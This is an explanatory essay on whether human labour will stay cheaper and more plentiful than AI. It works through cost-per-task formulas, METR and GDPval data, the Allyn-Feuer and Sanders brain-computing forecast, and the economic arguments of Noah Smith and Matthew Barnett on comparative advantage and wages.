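# Whether human labour will stay cheaper and more plentiful than AI, and what past AI forecasts say about it

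## What the claims say and how they can be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, draft reports and answer customers, work that employers otherwise pay people to do. How much of that work AI takes over depends partly on what the systems can do, what they cost to run, and how many of them the world's computers can run at once. Some people argue that AI will remain inferior to humans in practice, however capable it becomes, because an advanced system would cost more to run than a person costs to employ, and because there are billions of people but few machines able to do their work.

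The argument combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The cost claim is that human work is, and will stay, cheaper than AI work of the same quality. The scale claim is that human workers will stay more numerous than the AI workers that chips, electric power and robots can support. For example, a system that translates as well as the best human translator would be too expensive to use at $1,000 a page. At $1 a page, it would still be too scarce to replace the profession if the available chips could run only a hundred copies.

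People often fail to distinguish ability from cost. *A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines transformative AI as AI that outperforms humans in all cognitive and physical labour, and adds that such systems need not be cheaper than humans. A system could therefore outperform people and still go unused because it is too expensive. The AI researcher David Krueger pointed out in testimony to Canada's parliament (published on openparliament.ca) that AI does not have to do a job better if it can do it much more cheaply, so employers might replace competent people with less competent machines.

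### True today, true for a decade or two, true for good

Each claim comes in three strengths, and people who defend one often shift to another. Someone may mean only that human work is cheaper today. In Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now*, for example, an Nvidia vice president says that computing costs his team far more than its employees do. Invoices and payroll records are enough to settle a claim like that, but it implies nothing about 2035. The headline of Vesti.bg's *AI е по-скъп от човешките служители (засега)*, "AI is more expensive than human employees (for now)" in English, limits the claim to the present, and the article adds that few industry leaders expect the situation to last.

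A stronger version is that people will remain cheaper or more plentiful than AI for the next decade or two. One example is the forecast that AI able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less has under a 1% chance of arriving by 2043. Since AI may still become cheap eventually under this version, the case for it depends on how fast prices can fall and how fast factories and power stations can grow.

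The strongest version of the claims is that they will always be true. Defending it requires a limit that no later improvement can cross, not just an argument about speed. In a comment on *AGI will not make labor worthless*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people on nearly all cognitive tasks), one participant said that AGI would not have to be free to run, only highly scalable and cheaper than the minimum cost of keeping a human alive, because a person cannot work for less than that indefinitely. On LessWrong, a reader of *AGI will not make labor worthless* disputed the view that humanoid robots will never undercut cheap service workers, on the grounds that higher pay increases the supply of robots but not of humans.

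Only the two stronger versions are forecasts. Nobody can check them yet, so confidence in them has to rest on the quality of the arguments and on how accurate similar arguments have been, which the record of AI forecasting can help show. That record has no bearing on what Nvidia paid for computing last year.

### Terms for models and computing

A model acquires its abilities in training, when computers adjust the numbers inside it until it predicts a very large body of text or other data well. Inference means running the finished model to do work. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), a proposal for trading AI usage like a commodity, treats training as a fixed cost that the developer pays once and inference as a cost that recurs with every use. The cost claim mostly concerns inference, because a developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers, though some of it ends up in the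 price. A firm can't spread the cost of training a person in the same way, because a trained worker can't be copied.

Language models read text in tokens, chunks that average about three-quarters of an English word (Vesti.bg), and write it one token at a time. Most developers charge by the token. Business Today's *Why AI agents are costing companies more than the employees they replaced* explains that the charge covers the request, the model's intermediate reasoning and the answer. The price of a token is therefore a poor guide to the price of a task. A model that charges half as much per token but uses ten times as many costs five times as much for the same job. McKinsey consultants give companies a similar warning in *McKinsey*, a Fortune article on why savings per token have not raised profits (Estrada, 2026).

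A FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single piece of arithmetic on a computer, such as one multiplication. Total FLOP measures the size of a computing job, and FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measures the speed of a machine. Poleg's *The 50 Words That Explain AI* puts the largest training runs at about 10^18 FLOP in 2010 and nearly 10^27 today, an almost billionfold increase. The scale claim depends on FLOP/s, since a chip's speed limits how many AI workers it can support.

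Frontier models are the most capable ones available at a given date. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI by comparison with today's most advanced systems, so a frontier model may be one of the cheap ones a year later. A statement that "AI" costs more than people is incomplete without the model and the task.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, introduced the time horizon as a measure of AI ability in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and times them, runs an AI agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the humans took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that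 a two-hour horizon refers to the time a person needs, and that the AI usually finishes several times faster. It also cautions that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and have clear criteria that a program can score, and that agents do worse on messier work. The human times are more typical of a new hire or outside contractor than of an employee who already knows the project. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

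### A test for the cost claim

Suppose that one attempt by an AI costs *c* in model fees, that checking the attempt takes human time worth *v*, and that a fraction *p* of attempts are good enough to accept. If the attempts are independent, like throws of a die, it takes 1/*p* of them on average to get one that passes. An accepted result then costs

(*c* + *v*) / *p*

and the figure to compare it with is the wage multiplied by the hours a person would need.

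*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses the simpler ratio *c*/*p* and compares it with a human expert's fee. If a model never succeeds, *p* is zero and the cost is infinite, which is correct for a task the model can't do. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study of professional tasks, adds the reviewer's time and arrives at the full formula for the case where a person keeps trying the model until an output passes.

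A two-hour task costs $240 when done by someone who earns $120 an hour. Suppose each AI attempt costs $5 in model fees and $60 for half an hour of checking, and half the attempts succeed, as one might expect from a model whose time horizon is about two hours. AI then costs $65 per attempt and $130 per accepted result, a little over half the human price. The table varies one quantity at a time.

| Case | *c* | *v* | *p* | Cost of an accepted result | Cheaper route |
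|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $5 | $60 | 0.5 | $130 | AI |
| Model is free | $0 | $60 | 0.5 | $120 | AI |
| Model costs ten times as much | $50 | $60 | 0.5 | $220 | AI |
| Checking takes an hour | $5 | $120 | 0.5 | $250 | Human |
| One attempt in four succeeds | $5 | $60 | 0.25 | $260 | Human |

Making the model free would save only $10, and the AI would still be cheaper than the human if its fees rose tenfold. The human would become cheaper if checking took twice as long or the AI's success rate halved. With these numbers, computing is the smallest part of the cost, though that would change for long jobs on which agents use far more tokens.

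The same reversal appears in real data. Patwardhan and colleagues compared costs on 220 *GDPval* tasks, where the human expert's work cost $361 on average and reviewing a model's work cost $86. On fees alone, the older model GPT-4o was 5,172 times cheaper than the expert. But graders preferred its work only 12.5% of the time, and with review and repeated attempts included, it cost about 1.9 times as much as the expert. GPT-5 won 39% of the time and came out 1.63 times cheaper than the expert on the same calculation. These results depend heavily on the standard of acceptance. Work counted as a success only if graders rated it better than the expert's, and their most common verdict on GPT-5's losing entries was "acceptable but subpar". For an employer content with acceptable work, *p* would be higher and the cost lower.

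The cost of checking varies greatly between kinds of work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) separates tasks whose results a machine can verify, such as code that comes with tests, from tasks that a person has to judge, such as product strategy. In the example, automatic tests that cut *v* to $5 would lower the price of an accepted result to $20. If the reviewer has to redo the calculation to know whether it is right, the AI has saved very little.

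The wage has less effect than one might expect, because a higher wage raises the cost of checking the AI's work as well as the cost of doing the task by hand. With half an hour of checking per attempt and two attempts per success, the AI route costs one hour's wage plus $10 in fees, against two hours' wage by hand. The two are equal at $10 an hour. Below that the person is cheaper, so the cost claim could be true in one country and false in another, even with the same model and task. In *EULER* (2026), an experiment with AI agents in mathematics, the full system cost 1.03 times as much as a plainer AI search at an assumed expert wage of $100 an hour, and 1.21 times as much at $400. This implies that the full system relied more heavily on human time than the plainer search did.

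### Repeated failures and missed errors

The assumption that attempts are independent is often wrong. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on around a third, always failed on around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying doesn't help with tasks the model always fails.

If that pattern holds for the $240 task and the AI succeeds half the time on the mixed third, a worker who tries the AI once and does the task by hand if it fails spends $185 on average. Allowing a second attempt raises the average to $197.50, though it would lower it to $157.50 if the attempts were independent. Using the AI still costs less than $240, but the saving is much smaller than the formula's expected cost of $130 suggests. A worker who could tell in advance which tasks the model always fails would spend less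 than one who follows either of these retry rules.

The formula also assumes that checking catches every bad result. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, argues that studies should report the extra errors that get past the reviewer alongside the time saved, and should state the loss per error at which the tool stops being worth using. A tool that saves 18 minutes a task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks saves time overall only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later. In the example above, the saving is $110. If the AI route let through five more bad results per hundred than the human does, it would save money only if each one cost less than $2,200.

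A firm could skip the checking, but it would first need to know that the model rarely fails. Lijo calculates that checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong, if each error takes ten hours to fix and his assumptions about how quickly a reviewer finds errors hold. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is that low takes 352 consecutive checked drafts without a failure.

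Some omissions instead bias the comparison somewhat against AI. Patwardhan and colleagues include the cost of reviewing the model's work but not the human's, although supervisors do review human work, and they ignore the chance that the human's result is also unacceptable. Wage times hours therefore underestimates the cost of an accepted human result.

### From a present price to a forecast

To test the scale claim, one can divide the FLOP/s of the chips available for inference by the FLOP/s needed to run one worker's worth of AI, then compare the result with the number of people who do that work. The first figure rises as manufacturers build more chips, and the second falls as developers find ways to do the same work with less computing. Physical jobs also require a count of robots.

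Forecasting the cost claim likewise requires forecasting *c*, *v*, *p* and the wage for the same future year. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will level off, slow down, hold steady or accelerate dramatically, so *p* alone is very uncertain.

Some forecasters have said AI would soon do things that then took decades, and others have said "not for a very long time" of things that arrived within a few years. It is easy to make either mistake with the formula. Someone who sees *p* rise in demonstrations but forgets *v* will conclude that AI is about to undercut people, while someone who assumes *c* and *p* will stay at today's values will conclude that it never will. A record full of forecasts that were too early would be a reason to distrust predictions that human labour is about to lose its price advantage. Forecasts that were too late count against the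 two stronger versions of the cost claim and the scale claim.

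## Estimates from the brain and from computer chips

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, quantify the cost claim and the scale claim with numbers that anyone can recalculate. Ari Allyn-Feuer ran AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI whose doctoral research was on semiconductor physics. They wrote the paper for a contest held by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. They estimated the chance of AGI by 2043 at 0.4%, compared with the contest judges' estimates of roughly 10% to 45%.

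Their forecast concerns transformative AGI, which they define as AI that does nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, and does so at scale by 2043. They set human cost at $25 an hour. The AI's cost must stay within that limit, including inference, a share of training, and a robot body where the job needs one. About 90% of the world's workers earn less than $25 an hour, so the standard is generous to AI. To undercut the median worker, who they estimate earns about $1 an hour, AI would have to be about 25 times cheaper than the limit.

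### Ten steps and their product

The paper breaks the event into ten steps and estimates the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded.

| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| Someone finds a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
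| Companies invent cheap, capable robots and build them at scale | 60% |
| Industry builds enough chips and power plants | 46% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

Only the third, fourth and fifth steps concern cost and scale. Their probabilities multiply to 4.4%, and those of the other seven steps multiply to 9%. The paper's forecast for the cost claim itself is 16%. Quoting 0.4% as the chance that AI becomes cheaper than people would be misleading, because much of the doubt behind that figure is about algorithms, training, regulation and war.

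If $10 of the $25 hourly budget goes to the robot's body, and the body lasts 20,000 hours, it can cost up to $200,000. Boston Dynamics sold its dog-like robot Spot for $75,000, and from that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders guess that the company's larger humanoid, Atlas, would cost about $200,000. Tesla has talked of selling a humanoid for $20,000. The price therefore looks attainable, though nobody was building such robots in anything close to the numbers required. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers who think AI can transform the economy without bodies to set the probability of this step to 100%.

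The paper considers seven levels of demand for chips and power, and treats them as equally likely. They range from under 100,000 silicon wafers (the discs from which manufacturers cut chips) to over a billion, each with a matching number of power plants. The chance of meeting the demand is 98% at the lowest level, 34% at ten million wafers and under 1% at the highest, with an average of 46% across the seven levels. The amount of computing each AI worker needs therefore affects both the price of AI labour and the number of chips required.

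### What a brain's worth of computing costs

To estimate the running cost, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders ask how much arithmetic a human brain performs and what the same amount would cost on rented chips. They put the brain at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100, which was new in 2023, can reach 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s under ideal conditions, but they count only about 10^15 of that as useful. The lowest cloud price they found in May 2023 was $4.76 an hour. They assumed a very large buyer would pay $2.50, and they put the minimum at about $1 an hour, which covers the chip and its electricity over five years.

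At the lower brain estimate the sum is

(10^20 ÷ 10^15) × $2.50 = $250,000 per hour

and at the higher one it is $2.5 million. These figures are 10,000 and 100,000 times the $25 target. The paper asks for an improvement of at least five orders of magnitude because the $25 also has to pay for training and robots.

The cost of training matters less when it is spread over many hours of work. Thirty years of brain activity at 10^21 FLOP/s comes to about 10^30 FLOP, which would cost about $700 billion at the same prices. The paper's upper estimate for training is 100,000 times larger, but it would also come to $700 billion if costs fell by a factor of 100,000. Spread over tens of billions of hours of work, that would add about $10 an hour.

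Other estimates of the brain's computing power give a very different result. In a 2020 draft report on how much computing advanced AI might need, Ajeya Cotra put the brain at about 10^15 FLOP/s and used 10^16 in several of her calculations. Joseph Carlsmith, in a report for Open Philanthropy, used four methods, whose results Allyn-Feuer and Sanders summarise as a range from 10^15 to 10^21 FLOP/s. The table repeats the calculation for the different estimates. It uses the paper's estimate of 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and other equipment, and its electricity price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. The rental price already includes electricity.

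| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | H100s | Rental per hour | Electricity per hour | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 (Cotra; low end of Carlsmith) | 1 | $2.50 | $0.10 | 1.4 kW |
| 10^16 (Cotra, with a margin) | 10 | $25 | $1 | 14 kW |
| 10^20 (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, low) | 100,000 | $250,000 | $10,000 | 140 MW |
| 10^21 (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, high) | 1,000,000 | $2.5 million | $100,000 | 1.4 GW |

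By Cotra's lower estimate, matching the brain's computing power in 2023 already cost only a tenth of the $25 target. Almost all the disagreement is about how much computing the brain does, because chip prices are public.

### Why the estimates of the brain differ so much

Cotra estimates that the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP/s. The brain has about 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each one passes on a signal about once a second on average. The estimate assumes that each signal counts as one FLOP.

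Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think this is too low for two reasons. One is that a real neuron is much more complicated than an artificial one, which adds up some weighted numbers and applies a simple function to the total. A synapse contains hundreds of proteins, and they argue that so many would not have evolved if a single number were enough to describe what a synapse does. They also cite an experiment by Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained an artificial network to predict the signals of one pyramidal neuron, the most common kind in the human brain. The network needed about 1,000 artificial neurons, which adds three orders of magnitude to the estimate.

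The other reason is that Cotra counts only the signals that synapses pass on, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also count a neuron's decisions not to fire. They compare counting only the firings to measuring a computer file by its 1s and ignoring the 0s. Since a neuron can fire about 100 times a second, they count 100 decisions a second instead of one firing, which adds two more orders of magnitude. Adding all five orders of magnitude to Cotra's 10^15 to 10^16 gives 10^20 to 10^21.

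Both corrections are open to question. The number of artificial neurons needed to copy a biological one is an upper limit on its useful computation, because a faithful copy also reproduces details that may contribute nothing to thinking. One critic of the paper argued that the proteins in a synapse have many jobs besides computing, so their number is weak evidence about FLOP/s. In reply, Sanders accepted that a smaller network might have copied the neuron just as well, and that a neuron able to fire 100 times a second does not necessarily carry that much information. He also granted that it would probably take many synapses to imitate one artificial neuron. He said he could easily be persuaded to lower his estimate somewhat, and that a cut of one or two orders of magnitude would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%.

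The same critic raised a physical objection based on the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, which is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. If each FLOP erases 16 bits, a brain performing 10^20 FLOP/s must use at least 5 of its roughly 20 watts on erasure alone. At 10^21 FLOP/s, erasure would take 48 watts, more than the brain's total. Sanders disputed the premise, because a multiplication that keeps one of its inputs need not erase 16 bits. He also said he did not believe that brains run at the limit. The objection doesn't refute the high estimate, but it means the top of the range requires either a very efficient brain or a looser definition of a FLOP.

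### Why the brain may not set the price of AI

Even a perfect measurement of the brain would not be enough to work out what AI costs, because an AI can do the same job in a different way. A pocket calculator multiplies with a few thousand transistors, while a person doing the same calculation uses a very large number of neurons. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make this point themselves and give two more reasons why AI might need less computing than a brain. An AI that answers phones does not have to run a sense of smell or athletic reflexes. AI systems also often work from text and records, which people have already condensed from raw experience.

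They also see reasons why it might need more. Engineers have had trouble matching muscles and photosynthesis, which evolution refined over a very long time, and early versions of any technology tend to be inefficient. The paper therefore treats the brain as only the middle of a very wide range.

The 16% comes from combining that range with a forecast for chips. The paper lists ten levels of computing that an AI might need to replace one person, from 10^16 FLOP/s or less to 10^25 or more, and gives each a 10% chance. It then lists five possible improvements in the amount of computing a dollar buys: none (2%), tenfold (50%), a hundredfold (40%), a thousandfold (6%), and ten-thousandfold or more (2%). The combinations that bring the cost below $25 an hour add up to just under 16%. Four others give exactly $25, and including them would raise the total to about 25%. Leaving them out is defensible,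 since at $25 computing would use up the entire budget.

Adopting Cotra's view of the brain instead means moving all ten levels down by five orders of magnitude. If the forecast for chips stays the same, this raises the 16% to about 66%. The overall forecast rises only from 0.4% to 1.6%, because the other nine steps don't change. Someone could therefore reject the paper's view of the brain entirely and still get a low number from its method, but would no longer have much of an argument that AI will be too expensive.

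The paper also concludes that if AGI at human cost exists by 2043, it will almost certainly (over 99%) be because it needs far less computing than a brain. On this view, the cost claim depends mainly on how efficient AI software becomes, and measurements of neurons have little bearing on that.

### Energy and the brain's 20 watts

Comparing the energy use of brains and chips adds no independent evidence about cost, because the result depends on the same disputed estimate of how many operations the brain performs per second. The brain uses 20 watts, which people often cite as evidence that machines will never compete. An H100 with its supporting equipment draws 1.4 kilowatts, as much as 70 brains. The chip uses 70 times as much energy per operation as the brain if the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, and seven million times as much if it performs 10^20.

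It also uses the wrong price, because an employer pays a wage, which is far more than the cost of the electricity a brain would use. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, 20 watts costs about a seventh of a cent per hour. For $10 an hour, a machine could draw around 140 kilowatts, roughly 7,000 times the power of a brain, and leave $15 of a $25 hourly wage for everything else. A machine can therefore be far less efficient than a brain and still be much cheaper than a person. The comparison should also use energy per finished job, which falls if the machine works faster than a person and rises if it needs many attempts.

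Energy becomes a serious obstacle only if the high estimates of the brain apply to AI as well. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculate that a system needing 10^21 FLOP/s would use $100,000 of electricity an hour, and that free chips would not help. They consider four ways out:

- Electricity could become vastly cheaper, most likely through nuclear fusion. But 100 million such systems at about a gigawatt each would use 10^17 watts, the same order of magnitude as all the sunlight reaching the Earth, and the waste heat would make the planet uninhabitable. They give this route less than 1%.
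- Transistors could use far less energy. At room temperature, cutting the current through an ordinary transistor tenfold takes a change of at least 60 millivolts at its control terminal, which limits how far designers can lower the voltage before current leaks through transistors that are meant to be off. They give this route less than 1% too.
- Chips could use fewer transistors for each operation. The trend at the time implied a gain of about seven times in fifteen years, and even a hundredfold gain would cover less than half the distance.
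- AI could need far fewer operations, which they find the hardest of the four to rule out.

Together, these limits make a good case against running 100 million simulated brains at 10^21 FLOP/s each, but they do not prevent an AI from doing a person's work at 10^16 FLOP/s, which would use about $1 of electricity an hour on 2023 chips.

### The forecast for chips, and what models already do

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected a dollar to buy about 38 times as much computing after fifteen years, and allowed another five years to build the chips in quantity. They based this on the step from Nvidia's A100 system in 2020 to its H100 system in 2023, which delivered 3.2 times as many FLOP/s for 1.5 times the price. That is a 2.1-fold gain per dollar, or about 27% a year, close to the 26% that the research group Epoch AI had measured for graphics chips from 2006 to 2021. The previous step, from the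 V100 to the A100, had brought a 4.1-fold gain. They expected progress in manufacturing to keep slowing and thought chip design had the most room left to improve.

At 27% a year, the price of 10^15 useful FLOP/s should halve in three years, from $2.50 an hour in 2023 to about $1.20 in 2026. The $2.50 was already a discount on the $4.76 that the cheapest cloud provider charged, so an H100 that later rents for $2.50 has only reached the price the paper assumed for 2023. Rental prices also depend on demand, so a shortage can raise them even while chips improve.

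Even a much faster fall in the price of computing would change little here. At $1 an hour per H100, a brain's worth of computing costs $100,000 an hour on the paper's lower estimate and $1 on Cotra's. Better chips might determine whether AI is cheaper than human labour if AI needs about 10^17 or 10^18 FLOP/s. A 38-fold gain would cut the hourly cost from $250 to about $7 in the first case, and from $2,500 to about $66 in the second.

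The performance of recent models is more informative. In OpenAI's *GDPval* study, GPT-5 was cheaper than experts whose work cost an average of $361 per task. At $250,000 an hour, $361 pays for about five seconds on a machine with 10^20 FLOP/s. Developers may sell access below cost, but hardly by the factor of thousands needed to reconcile these figures. AI therefore already does some professional tasks with far less computing than the paper attributes to a brain.

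This evidence supports the lower levels of the paper's range, and 16% now looks too low for desk work. The evidence is weaker for the full definition, which covers nearly all tasks, because the tasks that AI does cheaply today may be the ones that need the least computing. A machine that can also teach children to swim or run a kitchen could need much more.

### Multiplying ten probabilities

Many readers objected to the method itself, because multiplying ten uncertain steps produces a small result almost automatically. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the mistake behind many such forecasts the multiple-stage fallacy. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by treating it as six stages with even odds at each. But a candidate who has survived five stages probably has a better than even chance at the sixth.

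Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss Silver's error and say they avoided it by making each probability conditional on the earlier steps. For example, their 46% for chips and power assumes that cheap AGI already exists to run on them, and they would put it much lower without that assumption. They also point out that the same method yields 41% for 2100, with a 75% chance that running costs fall below $25 an hour, so it can produce high numbers. Because the 2100 figures count against the claim that human work will always be cheaper, the paper supports human work staying cheaper only for the next two decades.

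Using conditional probabilities doesn't remove every problem. One critic objected that strength in one step can make up for weakness in another. Very good software needs fewer chips and can manage with clumsier robots, so success depends on how strong the steps are in combination, whereas the paper requires every step to succeed. If five independent quantities each have a 50% chance of being above average, the chance that all five are above average is about 3%, but the chance that their sum is above average is 50%. The paper does let software and hardware offset each other within the 16%, but it doesn't allow offsets between that step and the ones for robots, war or regulation.

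The steps are also linked by timing. A war that delays AI by five years matters if the technology would otherwise have arrived in 2041, but hardly matters if it would have arrived in 2031. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected success to come late in the period if it came at all, and they advise readers who expect it within five or ten years to lower their estimates of the derailment risks substantially. The list also has separate steps for events that slow AI down but none for events that speed it up. One critic thought there was perhaps a 20% chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make transformative AGI by 2043 more likely.

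Sanders thought the main disagreement was over whether AI would speed up its own development. He argued that millions of clever people do not work on AI research because nobody pays them to, so AI that cost as much as a researcher would not relieve a shortage. A critic replied that such an AI could work day and night, pass on what it learned to other copies, and start or stop immediately, which would make it worth several researchers for the price of one. If that is right, achieving the early steps raises the chances of the later ones by more than the paper allows for.

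The evidence for the multiple-stage fallacy is also weaker than its name suggests. A defender of multiplying probabilities stage by stage noted that Yudkowsky based the fallacy on two examples, one of which nobody can check yet, and that businesses routinely use the method to predict how many website visitors will buy something. It works well there because a firm can measure each stage on thousands of customers. Nobody can do that for the arrival of AGI, so the estimate is only as reliable as the ten separate judgements it multiplies.

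### Whether the definition should include cost

Another objection was that the paper answered the wrong question. The contest defined AGI by human cost, but according to its rules the judges were really interested in the threat that advanced AI might pose to humanity. One commenter argued that an expensive superhuman system could be just as threatening. Dropping the steps for running cost and robots raises the paper's result from 0.4% to about 4%, and also dropping those for chips and power raises it to about 9%.

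Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this. They distinguish dangers that need only one extraordinary act, such as designing a lethal virus, from dangers that arise when machines take over large amounts of ordinary work. Cost hardly matters for the first kind, and they took the contest to be about the second. The judges' wording is consistent with either reading.

The commenter's figures measure how likely AI is to reach the required ability if cost is ignored, so they don't test the cost claim.

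## What economic theory says about scarce computing power

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated what computing costs to produce. A firm that uses AI has to pay the market price, which can be much higher when firms compete for scarce chips. According to one argument, this scarcity will keep people employed even if AI becomes better than they are at everything, because there will never be enough computing to do all the world's work. AI would do the most valuable work and people would do the rest.

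Noah Smith made this argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), a post on his economics blog that drew a lot of criticism. He accepts that AI may one day outperform people at every task, but still thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that most people will have well-paid jobs.

### Comparative advantage and opportunity cost

The opportunity cost of using something is the value of its best alternative use. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if its opportunity cost of doing the task is lower than another producer's. Simply being better at the task is called absolute advantage. Smith borrows a textbook example of a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but employs the secretary anyway, because typing would take up time he could spend making deals, which is worth far more.

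The venture capitalist needs help only because his time is limited, and Smith argues that computing power limits AI in the same way. The world's supply is finite at any moment, however fast it grows, and human brains and muscles use none of it.

In his example, a unit of computing can produce $1,000 worth of medical care in an hour, or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 worth of care in an hour, and anything else she could do is worth much less. Suppose she could produce $20 worth of engineering. The AI is then five times as productive as she is at medicine and a hundred times as productive at engineering. If the AI does the engineering and she sees the patients, they produce $2,200 an hour. If they swap jobs, they produce $1,020.

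With a fixed stock of chips, engineering firms might pay $2,000 an hour for every unit of computing power they can get. A clinic would have to match that price for AI care worth only $1,000 an hour, so it does better to hire a doctor, whom it can pay up to $200 an hour.

### What happens when the stock of chips grows

Suppose manufacturers keep building chips. Engineering firms use the first ones on their best projects and later ones on less valuable projects, so they offer less for each extra unit of computing. Once the price drops below $1,000 an hour, clinics start renting computing too. A unit provides as much care in 12 minutes as the doctor does in an hour, so no clinic will pay her more per hour than 12 minutes of computing costs.

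| Price of a unit per hour | Price of 12 minutes | Most a clinic will pay the doctor per hour |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 (fixed stock) | $400 | $200 |
| $1,000 | $200 | $200 |
| $500 | $100 | $100 |
| $50 | $10 | $10 |
| $10 | $2 | $2 |

In the first row, the doctor's pay stops at $200 because her work is worth no more than that to patients. If building and running a unit costs $10 an hour, the price can't stay below $10 for long, so the process ends in the last row. The doctor has the same comparative advantage in medicine in every row, but the most she can earn falls by 99%.

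Readers told Smith that he underestimated how cheap computing would become. He replied that no amount of abundance makes comparative advantage irrelevant. He argued that more AI makes society richer, a richer society spends more on AI's best uses, and that spending raises the opportunity cost of using AI for anything else. In the example, the price would stay at $2,000 if demand for engineering grew as fast as the stock of chips. But if manufacturers can supply another unit for $10, they will keep building while the price is above that, and extra demand will lead to more chips rather than higher prices. Smith's reply therefore works only if something stops the supply of computing from expanding.

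He suggests that chipmaking has bottlenecks of its own, because energy prices have changed little while the cost of a chip factory, according to Rock's Law, doubles every four years. This is weak evidence that computing will stay scarce, because a more expensive factory can also produce far more computing. The yearly gains in computing per dollar that Epoch AI measured came while factories were becoming more expensive.

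Steve Newman (2024), in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, objected that Smith relied on a model whose simplifying assumptions fail in situations very different from the one it was made for. When Smith reposted his essay in 2026, he stressed that he had called well-paid jobs possible, not certain, and that they depended on limits that apply to AI but not to people. He also favoured laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need.

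### The comparison with horses

Horses are the standard counterexample. They still had a comparative advantage in pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, and their numbers collapsed anyway. Smith explains that horses needed urban land for stables and a lot of human care, and that people could use both more profitably for other things. Keeping a horse therefore came to cost more than its work was worth, even though feed calories were getting cheaper.

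Smith thinks the equivalent danger for people is competition for energy. If the owners of AI bid up the price of energy far enough, other people might be unable to afford fuel or even food. A doctor who earns $10 an hour could no longer live on her wage if data centres pushed the cost of her necessities from $5 to $15 for each hour she works. Smith mentions two cases of markets sending a local resource to distant buyers at the expense of people nearby: agribusiness taking most of the Colorado River's water, and cash crops that may have worsened a famine in India in the late 1800s.

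He expects most governments to tax AI's owners or limit AI's use of resources before people starve. That is a reasonable expectation, but by relying on it he concedes that comparative advantage alone would not protect people.

### Wages below subsistence

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), an essay for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett accepts that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. This means both sides gain from trade, but a person can gain and still not earn enough to eat. He guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below subsistence by 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125.

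His argument uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1

*Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *W* is land or any other resource in fixed supply. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds. If AI can do any job, each running copy counts as another worker, so *L* grows enormously.

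In the short run, *L* may grow much faster than *K*. Barnett notes that the world's supply of computing doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be very hard. If *a* is 0.6 and *L* grows a thousandfold and nothing else changes, the wage falls by 94%. He warns that this version is too simple, since AI would also help build factories and improve technology.

In the long run capital can grow along with labour, but the supply of land is fixed. If *L* and *K* both grow a thousandfold and *c* is 0.1, the wage falls by half, though a doubling of *A* would cancel the loss. So Barnett thinks it plausible that technological progress will hold wages up for many years after AGI arrives. But progress has physical limits. If productivity grew 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once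 innovation runs out, each further expansion of the AI workforce lowers the wage.

In an economy of humans alone, wages could not stay below subsistence, because starvation would shrink the workforce until wages recovered. With AI workers, the lowest possible wage would instead depend on the energy an AI needs, which could be less than a person needs.

The long-run argument seems sound if innovation ends, but that limit might be thousands of years away, so the argument is little help in predicting 2125. The forecast for 2045 depends on the short-run argument, in which AI workers multiply faster than the factories and roads they use. Barnett also allows for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer to deal with people.

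Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse, partly because people also earn income from investments. People who own little would depend on government payments or charity.

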